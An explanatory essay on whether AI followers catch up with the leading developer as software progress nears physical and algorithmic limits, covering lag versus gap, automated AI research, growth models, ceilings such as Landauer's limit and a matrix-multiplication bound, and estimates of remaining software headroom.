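# Convergence of AI leaders and followers as software progress approaches physical limits

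## What is the argument that AI followers catch up when software stops improving?

Among the companies that build the most capable AI systems, one leads and others follow some months behind. Forecasters disagree about how this gap will change once AI systems do the research that improves AI. Those who expect the followers to catch up argue that software cannot improve forever, so the leader will eventually run short of improvements while its followers still have plenty to make. They accept that the leader will pull away at first, because better AI would speed up its research and so produce still better AI. Many other forecasters expect this feedback to keep the leader ahead.

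### Software, effective compute, and two ways of being behind

In this debate, software means everything that makes AI better except computing hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper by the research group Forethought, counts as software training algorithms, artificially generated training data, enhancements that developers add after training, and ways of letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A better algorithm can substitute for extra chips, so researchers measure both with effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it.

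Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, explains "compute multipliers" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay. If a $10 million training run produces a model that solves 40% of some set of coding tasks, an innovation that acts as a twofold multiplier gets the same result for $5 million. Leading companies frequently find small multipliers (around 1.2) and occasionally find very large ones (around 10). Amodei guessed that together they came to about a fourfold gain per year, a figure that seems to include some hardware gains.

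Because such gains multiply, forecasters count them in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and six OOMs are a factor of a million. The ceiling is the highest level software can reach on given hardware. Headroom is the distance from today's software to that ceiling, measured in OOMs.

Much of the argument depends on distinguishing a follower's lag, which is how far it trails the leader in calendar time, from the gap, which is the difference in their software or capability at one moment. Suppose a follower always has the software the leader had six months earlier, and the leader's software has been improving fourfold a year. Then AI takes over the research, and the software improves ten-thousandfold (4 OOMs) at an even pace over a single year before hitting the ceiling.

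| Months after AI takes over | Leader's software | Follower's software | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| 6 | 100 | 1 | 100 times |
| 12 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 times |
| 18 | 10,000 | 10,000 | none |

The lag is six months in every row. If S(t) is the leader's software at time t, measured in OOMs, and L is the lag, then the gap is S(t) − S(t − L), which is just the progress the leader made during the last L months. Fast progress makes the gap large and no progress makes it zero. (A constant lag is an assumption, and a contestable one.)

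Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, has measured both the lag and the gap. It reported in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. The corresponding gap was 8 points on Epoch's capability index, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### AI that improves AI

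In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do AI research enlarge a developer's research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The version relevant here runs on software alone. Software suits such a loop because a developer can put an improved system back to work almost at once. Training a new leading model takes about three months, by Forethought's estimate, whereas building a new chip factory takes years.

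A loop of this kind can still slow down, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether it does depends on the returns to software research, or r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as good amounts to a workforce twice as large. If r is 1, each doubling of the software then takes as long as the one before. Doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

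It is very uncertain whether AI self-improvement will cause an intelligence explosion. Experiments need computing power as well as researchers, some tasks may be hard to automate, and long training runs can't be rushed. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher on AI governance, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't cause such an explosion, though he finds the possibility credible.

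The automation is well under way. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a small training program. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Humans were still clearly better at choosing which problems to work on. Even so, Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They judged that the productivity gains were not yet large enough to set off an explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

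### The claim that a lead can only grow

If AI research speeds up in proportion to the quality of the AI doing it, then the developer with the best AI improves fastest. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the position built on this reasoning the dominance doctrine. (They describe it without endorsing it. The rival doctrines in their survey are that humanity loses control of superintelligent AI, and that AI replaces much human labour without overturning the world order.)

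The doctrine goes roughly as follows. AI takes over most AI research, so human experts' abilities no longer limit progress. If chips or energy become the limit, AI helps to relieve that too. Progress then depends only on how good the best available AI is at AI research. From that point, any gap between the leader and the rest "could only grow over time", so even a small initial lead becomes insurmountable. The leader then turns its AI to weapons, cyberattack and missile defence, until it can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. In the doctrine, this position is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination.

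There are two claims here, that the lead in AI will grow and that the leader can turn it into power. The first does not account for improvements running out. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, explicitly lists it as an assumption that, beyond a certain point, the leader can maintain or even increase its lead indefinitely. Ó hÉigeartaigh grants that this is plausible.

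Amodei has put the idea more cautiously than the doctrine does. The 2025 essay considers a world in which China cannot obtain millions of advanced chips, so only the United States and its allies have very powerful AI for a time. Amodei says it is unclear whether that would last, but thinks it at least possible that, because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned of a "runaway advantage", in which the current leader "may be able to increase their lead" and may be hard to catch. Amodei's worry there is that an authoritarian state could gain this advantage first. Neither passage discusses what a limit on software would do to the lead.

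Anthropic's corporate position relies more on hardware. The company's policy paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), argues that more computing power allows more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and that these add up to "a durable lead in AI itself". Anthropic thinks tighter export controls might let the United States and its allies lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. By the arithmetic above, a lag of two years could mean an enormous software gap or none at all, depending on how fast the leader's software is improving at the time.

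At the end of 2026, followers trail the leaders by months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks in October. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring and found it about 8 months behind. The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests and suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

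These figures do not fit well with the boldest forecasts. An Anthropic pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". No such lead is visible yet. But the prediction was about the cycles after those models, and AI still does not run its own research unaided, so the dominance doctrine has hardly been tested. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* raises the possibility that the American lead is already widening because US firms use AI to develop their next models.

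### The convergence argument in four premises

The case for followers catching up needs all of the following:

1. On given hardware, there is a ceiling on how good AI software can get.
2. The leader gets near the ceiling first, and its progress slows.
3. Followers can reach the same ceiling.
4. By the time they do, the leader has not made its advantage permanent.

Few would dispute that software progress has a ceiling, since a finite amount of computation can only do so much, but the height of that ceiling is uncertain. Forethought very roughly estimates about 12 orders of magnitude of headroom, but it also finds fairly plausible a scenario in which the software explosion slows after about 3. Anthropic describes a future in which progress flattens near today's level, perhaps because scaling up present methods does not produce great research judgement, but considers it unlikely. If the headroom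 is very large, the leader might not slow down until long after its lead had settled everything that rivals cared about. The premise therefore depends on what could stop AI software from improving and on how much improvement is left.

If a follower stays a fixed time behind the leader, the capability gap between them starts to shrink as soon as the leader slows, before it reaches the software ceiling. But the follower may fall further behind in time, because worse AI researchers do slower research. It might need two years to cover ground that the leader covered in six months. Models of automated AI research give some idea of how a ceiling would change the gap for a follower some months behind. A leader that had exhausted its software improvements could also keep improving its AI through hardware. Forethought describes two further feedback loops, in which AI designs better chips and robots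 build more of them, though both are slower than the software loop.

Followers need both the methods and the hardware to reach the same ceiling as the leader. They can get methods from the leader through publication, copying, hiring, theft or distillation (training a model on the leader's outputs), or discover them independently. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) similarly divide China's AI capabilities into those its companies produce with domestic talent, data and chips and those they derive from the United States. They ask what the gap would become if American companies chose to slow down. A ceiling raises much the same question, since it would slow those companies whether or not they chose to. The history of other technologies that neared a limit is relevant to this premise, as is whether followers can reach the ceiling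 if the leader keeps its methods secret.

Differences in hardware weaken the conclusion that followers catch up. The ceiling applies to software on given hardware, so two developers who reach it have equally good software but may have very different amounts of effective compute. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. With identical software, China would remain about one order of magnitude behind until it obtained more chips. Compute shortages can also lengthen the lag. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas.

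Even if the first three premises are true, the dominance doctrine could still be right if the fourth is false. In the worked example, the leader's software is a hundred times better than the follower's for six months, and the advantage then disappears over the next six. A leader that could use that advantage decisively might not need it for longer. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. They also point out that even superhuman AI has to wait for experiments and supply chains, and that the spread of capabilities to others could help preserve checks on power. The researchers Tom Davidson and Daniel Kokotajlo have debated whether a leader can make its advantage permanent before followers catch up. The answer depends on how much a developer or a state could do in a year or so of overwhelming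 but temporary superiority.

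## What could stop AI software from improving?

Rapid progress in AI software could end because of diminishing returns, a ceiling, or a limit on speed. With diminishing returns, each improvement takes more research than the one before, but there is always another to find. At a ceiling, no further improvement is possible. With a limit on speed, each round of improvement takes some minimum time, such as the length of a training run, however good the researchers are.

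Suppose each round of research doubles the software, and the first round takes 12 months. Later rounds might then go like this:

| Round | Diminishing returns | Ceiling at 16 times the starting level | Minimum of 3 months per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 48 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 4 | 96 months | 12 months | 3 months |
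| 5 | 192 months | never | 3 months |

A real ceiling would probably slow progress before ending it. The speed limit does not help a follower with a constant lag catch up, because the leader keeps doubling its software every three months and the gap stays the same.

### Why the usual growth model has no ceiling

Several recent models of automated AI research descend from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives its central equation, which in slightly different letters is

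dA/dt = k × W^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software, W is the size of the research workforce and k is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is positive because good ideas get harder to find. (The returns to software research, r, are λ divided by β.)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, k × W^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed workforce, the growth rate falls as A rises, which is what diminishing returns means, but it stays above zero at every value of A. Automating the research doesn't change this. If the workforce consists of AI and grows in proportion to A, then A's rate of increase is proportional to A^(1 + λ − β). If λ = 1 and β = 2, so that r is one half, this exponent is zero and the software gains the same amount every year. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last, as in the table's column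 for diminishing returns, but the software eventually passes any finite level.

Ord points out that this endless improvement results from choosing a power law, and that more flexible equations can easily level off. The simplest is the logistic equation, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the height of the ceiling. Its growth rate is k(1 − A/K), so software two OOMs below the ceiling still grows at 99% of the full rate, and software one OOM below it at 90%. Nobody knows whether real AI software would follow this curve. If it did, a leader would get almost no warning of the ceiling until its software was within a factor of ten of it, and outsiders could infer very little about the ceiling's height from past growth rates.

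### The minimum time per round

Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes. A 1985 thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why this time matters. AIs doing research double the speed of the computers they run on, which doubles their own speed and halves the time until the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years.

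Ord proves that when AI improves in discrete rounds, capability can become infinite in finite time only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. The time each round takes must therefore shrink towards zero. Any fixed minimum prevents capability from becoming infinite in finite time, however large the gain from each round. With such a minimum, growth settles into a fast exponential if each round multiplies capability by the same factor, which Ord thinks plausible as a phase before AI nears a ceiling.

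Some loops are much quicker than others. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, designing a better way to pretrain a model takes months, and an AI can redesign its own scaffold (the program that surrounds a model and manages its tools and prompts) in seconds. But Ord expects the quick loops to stop producing gains early if nothing else changes, because a better scaffold can only improve what the same model does by so much.

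A speed limit of this kind still allows a very large lead. Forethought estimates that a training run takes about three months, so a developer could train four generations in a year. If each generation improved the software tenfold, the leader would gain four orders of magnitude in that year.

### Six ceilings

Ord lists six levels at which an intelligence explosion might end, and most of them are below the limits of intelligence itself. People who discuss such an explosion sometimes assume that it would end only at those limits.

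The highest limit on AI software is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and it could lose a game if its opponent started with a big enough advantage. Some chaotic systems, or systems full of other agents, might be impossible to predict.

The next limit is set by the amount of resources available. Even with the best possible algorithms and hardware, a civilisation confined to this solar system would have the energy of only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expanding to others would be slow. The ceiling in the convergence argument is a more modest version of this limit, in which the resource is a particular stock of chips.

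The third limit comes from the hardware paradigm. Even an ideal silicon chip may do far less computation per unit of energy than physics permits. This restricts software indirectly, by limiting how much computation it can use.

AI software could also stop improving because it reaches the limit of its algorithmic paradigm. Today's leading systems are neural networks, and the best possible neural network may perform much worse than the best possible program using the same amount of computation. A developer could perfect its neural networks and still be far from the best possible software, because further improvement would require a different kind of system.

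AI companies may run out of useful training data before software reaches physical limits. Existing data, and whatever a company could add during an intelligence explosion, lack much information about many fields, especially context and knowledge that people never put into words. Ord raises a related worry about reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Much recent progress has come from tasks whose answers a program can check, and performance may plateau on tasks that lack such a check.

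Lastly, progress could stall because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Ord gives no example, but one could be an AI that is excellent at tuning existing methods but poor at judging which new ones to try. It might keep refining its own paradigm without ever moving to a new one. In 2026, Anthropic still found humans clearly better at choosing which problems to work on.

If an explosion can stop at any of these levels, two projects may stop at different ones. The limits of intelligence and the best software for a given chip are the same for everyone, but the lower limits can differ between projects. A leader with exclusive data might level off above a follower with identical chips. Or the leader might commit to a paradigm with less room for improvement, in which case the follower would overtake it. So the premise that followers can reach the same ceiling is most likely to hold if software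 reaches the hardware's limit, and less likely the earlier progress stalls. An early stall may also be temporary, since a project that finds the next paradigm would start improving again.

### Hardware has a formula

Chips face a physical limit that can be calculated. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, equals Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule can erase at most roughly 3 × 10^20 bits.

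*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses the minimum energy needed to erase a bit to calculate a limit on the efficiency of AI chips. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it erases 8 bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. The paper rounds the total to 10, which allows 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10^13, so the limit is 3 million times higher, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

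The weakest step in the estimate is the assumption of 10 erasures. Improvement would be limited to 4.5 OOMs if practical circuits needed 1,000. Davidson and colleagues also cite Epoch AI's much lower estimate for the current chip paradigm, about a factor of 200. The limit covers only operations that erase information, so a reversible computer, which would keep enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle beat it.

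AI software has no known equivalent of Landauer's limit, which applies whatever a machine is used for. A limit on AI software would have to give the least computation needed for a particular ability, such as doing research as well as a good scientist. Nobody has proved one, so estimates of how much software could improve in total rely on comparisons with the human brain. Some individual pieces of software do have known limits, though.

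### The exact floor for matrix multiplication

Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The schoolbook method needs about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81, and by the summer of 2026 later work had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the best possible exponent to be 2. It can't be lower, because the result has n² entries to fill in.

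The true exponent for matrix multiplication is 9/4. OpenAI reached it with an AI-generated proof in October 2026, and on November 24 it proved that no method can do better. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the result also gives a minimum for each matrix size. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000, that is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method, so no algorithm of this kind can reduce the schoolbook count by more than a factor of 2,000.

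The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that OpenAI settled a second old question the same day by finding the exact minimum number of steps for the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing. The standard method, used since the 1960s, takes about N log N steps for N numbers, and the minimum is close to N times the square root of log N. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, the standard method takes less than five times as many steps as the best possible one.

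Neither theorem puts much of a limit on AI training. An exponent describes how the number of operations grows with matrix size, and a method with a lower exponent can still be slower on every matrix anyone uses. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that OpenAI's October proof gave "no competitive finite matrix size". *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) has since given an explicit algorithm with the same exponent, but Maier does not expect the new exponent to change practical computing. The time a chip takes also depends on things the exponent leaves out, such as moving numbers in and out of memory.

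The lower bound also assumes exact arithmetic on whole numbers or fractions, whereas chips work on bits. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) points out that nobody has proved a matching bound for circuits built from logical operations on bits, though its author, Bill Gasarch, would bet that one holds. Training doesn't need exact products anyway, and developers routinely use low-precision numbers to save computation.

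Most importantly, the theorem assumes a fixed number of multiplications. A training method that reached the same ability with a tenth as many would gain an order of magnitude without changing the exponent.

The history of the problem may be more useful here than the number. For decades, refinements of one approach, the laser method, slowly lowered the exponent towards 2.37. Then a different approach, based on multiplying polynomials, lowered it to 2.25 within weeks. The long stall near 2.37 was therefore a limit of the laser method, well above the lowest possible exponent. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proved that the new approach's ingredients could not give an exponent below 2.25, but until the November proof, a third approach might still have done better. Similarly, a leader whose software stopped improving could not tell from the lack of progress alone whether it had reached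 the ceiling or was one idea short of another large gain.

### Components with little room left

A kernel is a short program that carries out a basic operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a particular chip. Since the chip has a maximum rate of arithmetic, the kernel's maximum speed is easy to work out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of kernels that run at 50% efficiency, which better code could make at most twice as fast.

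Other parts of AI software have had far more room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut by a factor of 700 the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 model. Anthropic's models sped up a small training program 52-fold, but this was possible only because the original program wasted most of the chip's capacity or did a lot of unnecessary work. A well-tuned program would have had much less room to improve.

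Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where testing an improvement takes few resources. Researchers can test a faster kernel by running and timing it, while testing a new model architecture may take an expensive training run. The parts of AI software that are easiest to test may also have the least room left to improve. If so, some of the early gains from automated research would be rapid and then stop, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt".

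A spurt can also end without any component reaching its ceiling. Suppose training involves two necessary processes that each use half the computation, and AI improves only one of them. Cutting that process's computation to a tenth reduces the total from 100 units to 55, a speedup of 1.8 times. Cutting it to zero reduces the total to 50, so progress stops at a factor of two. From outside, this would look like a ceiling, but progress would resume as soon as AI learned to improve the other process. A follower that caught up during the pause could soon fall behind again.

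### The floor on predicting text

Language models first learn by predicting text, and no model can do this perfectly. If a sentence could continue in two equally likely ways, even the best possible predictor is wrong half the time. Researchers measure prediction by loss, which is the average penalty for assigning low probability to what actually comes next, or by perplexity, which is the same quantity on a different scale. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has left at each step. If every step in a text had two equally likely continuations, the lowest possible perplexity would be 2.

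The error that remains at that point comes from the text itself, so no model can remove it. Nobody can observe its size directly for ordinary writing, so researchers estimate it by measuring the loss of larger and larger models and extending the curve. Perplexity therefore has a minimum, though its value is uncertain. If perplexity captured everything that makes AI capable, that minimum would also limit how capable AI could become.

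AI companies are now arguing about how much perplexity captures. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own measurements and proposed perplexity as a shared yardstick for comparing developers and setting safety standards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the proposal at length and thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one such measure.

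Anthropic's chief science officer was more critical. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, where models learn to solve science problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of Kaplan's article, gives the figures for several OpenAI models on a general index of capability:

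| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four models at predicting text but only third in capability. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same loss, yet their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Kaplan's other two objections are that developers could shift the loss by changing how they train a model or format the test, and that a cap on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

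Open-weight models show a similar pattern. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among models with the same underlying perplexity, capability still rises about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% range 35% to 75%). Ivanov was unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

An AI company could therefore reach the lowest possible prediction loss and still have a lot of software progress left to make. Models with similar average loss can also differ greatly in ability. The steps of difficult proofs are a tiny fraction of the text a model learns from, so a model that gets them right may have almost the same loss as one that doesn't.

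Other measures have the opposite fault and rise without limit while the underlying ability levels off. Ord's example is the average time between mistakes, which becomes infinite when a system reaches 100% reliability on some set of tasks, even if it is no good at anything else. Effective compute, the usual unit for headroom, could mislead in the same way. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make current kinds of AI good at tasks whose answers nobody can score cleanly. Software might then have many OOMs of efficiency left to gain after it had stopped getting better at those tasks.

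## How much improvement is left?

Forecasters estimate how much improvement is left by comparing the computation used to train an AI with the computation a brain performs while a person grows up and learns. They then estimate how far the brain falls short of the best possible learner. The first step relies on rough estimates, and the second, which supplies more than half of the total estimated improvement, is mostly guesswork.

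### Thirteen orders of magnitude

In the February 2025 paper that calculated the limits of chips, Davidson and colleagues also estimated how much software could still improve. They looked at training efficiency, meaning how capable an AI becomes for a given amount of training computation, and estimated that a lifetime of human learning takes 10^24 operations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same figure and credits it to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. Spread over 30 years, or about a billion seconds, it comes to 10^15 operations per second. Brains don't do arithmetic the way chips do, so nobody can count these operations directly, and the figure depends on how much calculation one thinks a signal between two neurons is equivalent to.

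The AI in the comparison was hypothetical. GPT-2 took about 2 × 10^21 operations to train and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as many. Davidson and colleagues assumed another increase of the same size and called the result GPT-6, at a rounded 10^29 operations. (This was an extrapolation, so it tells us nothing about the models OpenAI later released under that name.)

If each of the model's operations is equivalent to one of the brain's, human learning is 10^29 / 10^24, or 100,000, times more efficient. Matching it would take 5 OOMs of software improvement. Davidson and colleagues then added 4 to 12 OOMs for ways a learner could surpass the brain, for a total of 9 to 17 OOMs, with a midpoint of 13.

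The 5 OOMs in this part of the estimate depend directly on a forecast of how large a training run developers will need to reach human-level AI. If 10^27 operations were enough, the gap would be only 3 OOMs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also puts AI's learning at about 100,000 times less efficient than a human's, but that figure comes from the same two numbers, so it isn't independent evidence.

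Davidson and colleagues think hardware could add almost as much again, with about 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute from better chips and another 5 from making more chips using energy captured on Earth.

### Six to sixteen

Six months later Davidson revised the estimate with Thomas Houlden in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The new estimate starts from the point when AI can fully automate AI research. They assumed that developers would train such an AI with 10^28 operations and that, when running, it would match a human expert using the same amount of computation. The gap to human learning is then 4 OOMs, which they widened to a range of 2 to 6 because both numbers are uncertain.

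They listed seven sources of improvement for the step beyond human learning and guessed the size of each. The OOM column below converts their factors to orders of magnitude.

| Improvement on human learning | Guessed factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Data: much more of it | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| Data: only relevant material | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Data: higher quality | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
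| Algorithm: no biological constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Algorithm: the best of human variation | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Algorithm: fundamentally better learning | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Algorithm: better coordination | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Total | | 4 to 14 |

A factor of 3 to 10 for relevance looks reasonable, because a human expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day studying anything relevant to AI research. The average is probably far lower once we count years of school spent on subjects like poetry and history. For quality, Davidson and Houlden point to how much faster people learn from an outstanding teacher, and suggest that AI could prepare still better material, including demonstrations of superhuman work.

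The brain also has biological constraints. Its signals travel slowly, and it can't use the same connection strengths in several places at once, whereas today's language models can. Each synapse adjusts itself using only nearby information, while AI training can adjust a whole network together. But evolution designed the brain's hardware and learning algorithm to fit each other, an advantage that a software explosion would lack.

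The remaining guesses have less support. Davidson and Houlden suggest that combining the best mutations found in different people might raise IQ by more than 100 points. They note that the genome holds at most about a billion bits, which limits how complex the brain's learning algorithm can be, while an AI could write a far longer algorithm. Copies of an AI could also share their internal states directly instead of talking. Davidson and Houlden say repeatedly that they don't know how large these gains would be.

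They thought 14 OOMs seemed extremely high and suspected that some gains were counted more than once, so they lowered the top of the range to 10. This gave 4 to 10 OOMs beyond human learning and 6 to 16 in total. They did not calculate how large the reduction should be.

An experiment on real AI software gives some idea of how much gains overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested a set of historical improvements one at a time and then together. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7 times, but the combined gain was only 7.9 times, about a third less when measured in OOMs. Shrinking Davidson and Houlden's 14 OOMs in the same proportion gives 9.4, close to their figure of 10. The match may be a coincidence, because these are very different kinds of improvement. But if gains overlap, the bottom of their range should shrink too,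 from 4 to 2.7 in the same proportion, and they left it at 4.

### The undertrained brain

The largest guess in the table, up to 5 OOMs, comes from applying DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling rule for language models to the brain. Under this rule, a network learns most efficiently from about 20 pieces of data for each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Forethought counts the brain's 10^14 synapses as parameters and assumes that a person takes in one piece of data per second for 30 years, or about 10^9 pieces. A network of that size would need about two million times as much data to learn most efficiently.

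A network smaller than an animal's brain, trained on more data, could learn as much with less computation. Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher who has studied AI scaling, calculated that this would reduce the computation by 4.5 orders of magnitude. A plausible reason that brains are so large relative to the data they learn from is that no animal lives long enough to study for thousands of years.

Taken literally, though, the calculation implies that a network using the brain's learning algorithm, with a better balance of size and data, could match a human after training on about 3 × 10^19 operations, which is 10^24 reduced by 4.5 OOMs. That is roughly a sixtieth of what it took to train GPT-2, a model that was barely coherent. This could be true, because the brain's algorithm may be vastly better than GPT-2's. But the calculation assumes that the rule holds for a very different kind of learner,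 far outside the conditions in which researchers tested it. It also assumes one piece of data per second, which is questionable because a second of sight and sound probably carries more information than a single word.

Software improvements can make an AI more capable with the same computation, or they can achieve the same capability with less computation. Forethought's OOMs refer to the first kind of improvement, but Besiroglu's calculation refers to the second, and the two may have different limits. Computation can only be cut so far, since no software will ever make a pocket calculator perform like a top human expert. A large reduction in the computation needed for one level of capability also might not translate into an equally large improvement beyond that level.

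The historical record has the same limitation. The largest measured gains in training efficiency hold performance at GPT-2's level, so they show how much more efficiently developers can now reproduce an old model, not how much better a model can get on a fixed budget. Forethought acknowledges that its headroom of six to sixteen OOMs far exceeds any gain yet measured, the largest being about 2 OOMs in three years. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold reduction from 2019 to 2026, or almost 3 OOMs, but Forethought's range is still between two and nearly six times as many.

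### Could the range be much too high or too low?

Forethought reports that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who have researched AI and economic growth, doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one OOM. This is much lower than the 6 to 16 OOMs of headroom, but it describes how long progress would keep accelerating, which can end long before software reaches its ceiling. In Forethought's own model, r starts at a median of 1.2 and falls steadily to zero at the ceiling, so it drops below 1, and progress stops accelerating, after about a sixth of the distance. With 11 OOMs of headroom, that is less than 2 OOMs. This is close to the sceptics' view of how long progress would keep accelerating. The larger disagreement is over whether slower but still substantial progress would follow.

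Some evidence favours an early slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by the evaluation group METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, then roughly stalled after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human researchers' returns diminished much more slowly, with each further 1% of speed costing an estimated $2,500. The agents therefore stalled because of their own limitations, well before the software ran out of improvements. More capable agents might go further, but an explosion that began with agents like these could end early.

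A more fundamental objection is that evolution may already have made the brain close to the best possible learner. Brains use a lot of energy, and natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve them. The brain's energy efficiency gives this some support. At 10^15 operations per second and about 20 watts, it performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, roughly five times as many as an AI chip from early 2025. But the limit that Davidson and colleagues derived from the physics of erasing information is about 600,000 times higher than the brain's figure. The brain may be close to the best living cells can do, but that leaves a lot of room for machines to improve. The brain's energy efficiency also doesn't prove that its learning algorithm is efficient.

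Even a perfect learning algorithm would benefit from better data. The next table shows how the estimate changes if one rejects different parts of the argument. Only the published range is corrected for double counting.

| Assumption | OOMs beyond human learning | Total headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Published range | 4 to 10 | 6 to 16 |
| All seven guesses, with no overlap | 4 to 14 | 6 to 20 |
| The brain is not undertrained | 3 to 9 | 5 to 15 |
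| Only the brain's data can improve | 2 to 8.5 | 4 to 14.5 |
| Human learning is the ceiling | 0 | 2 to 6 |

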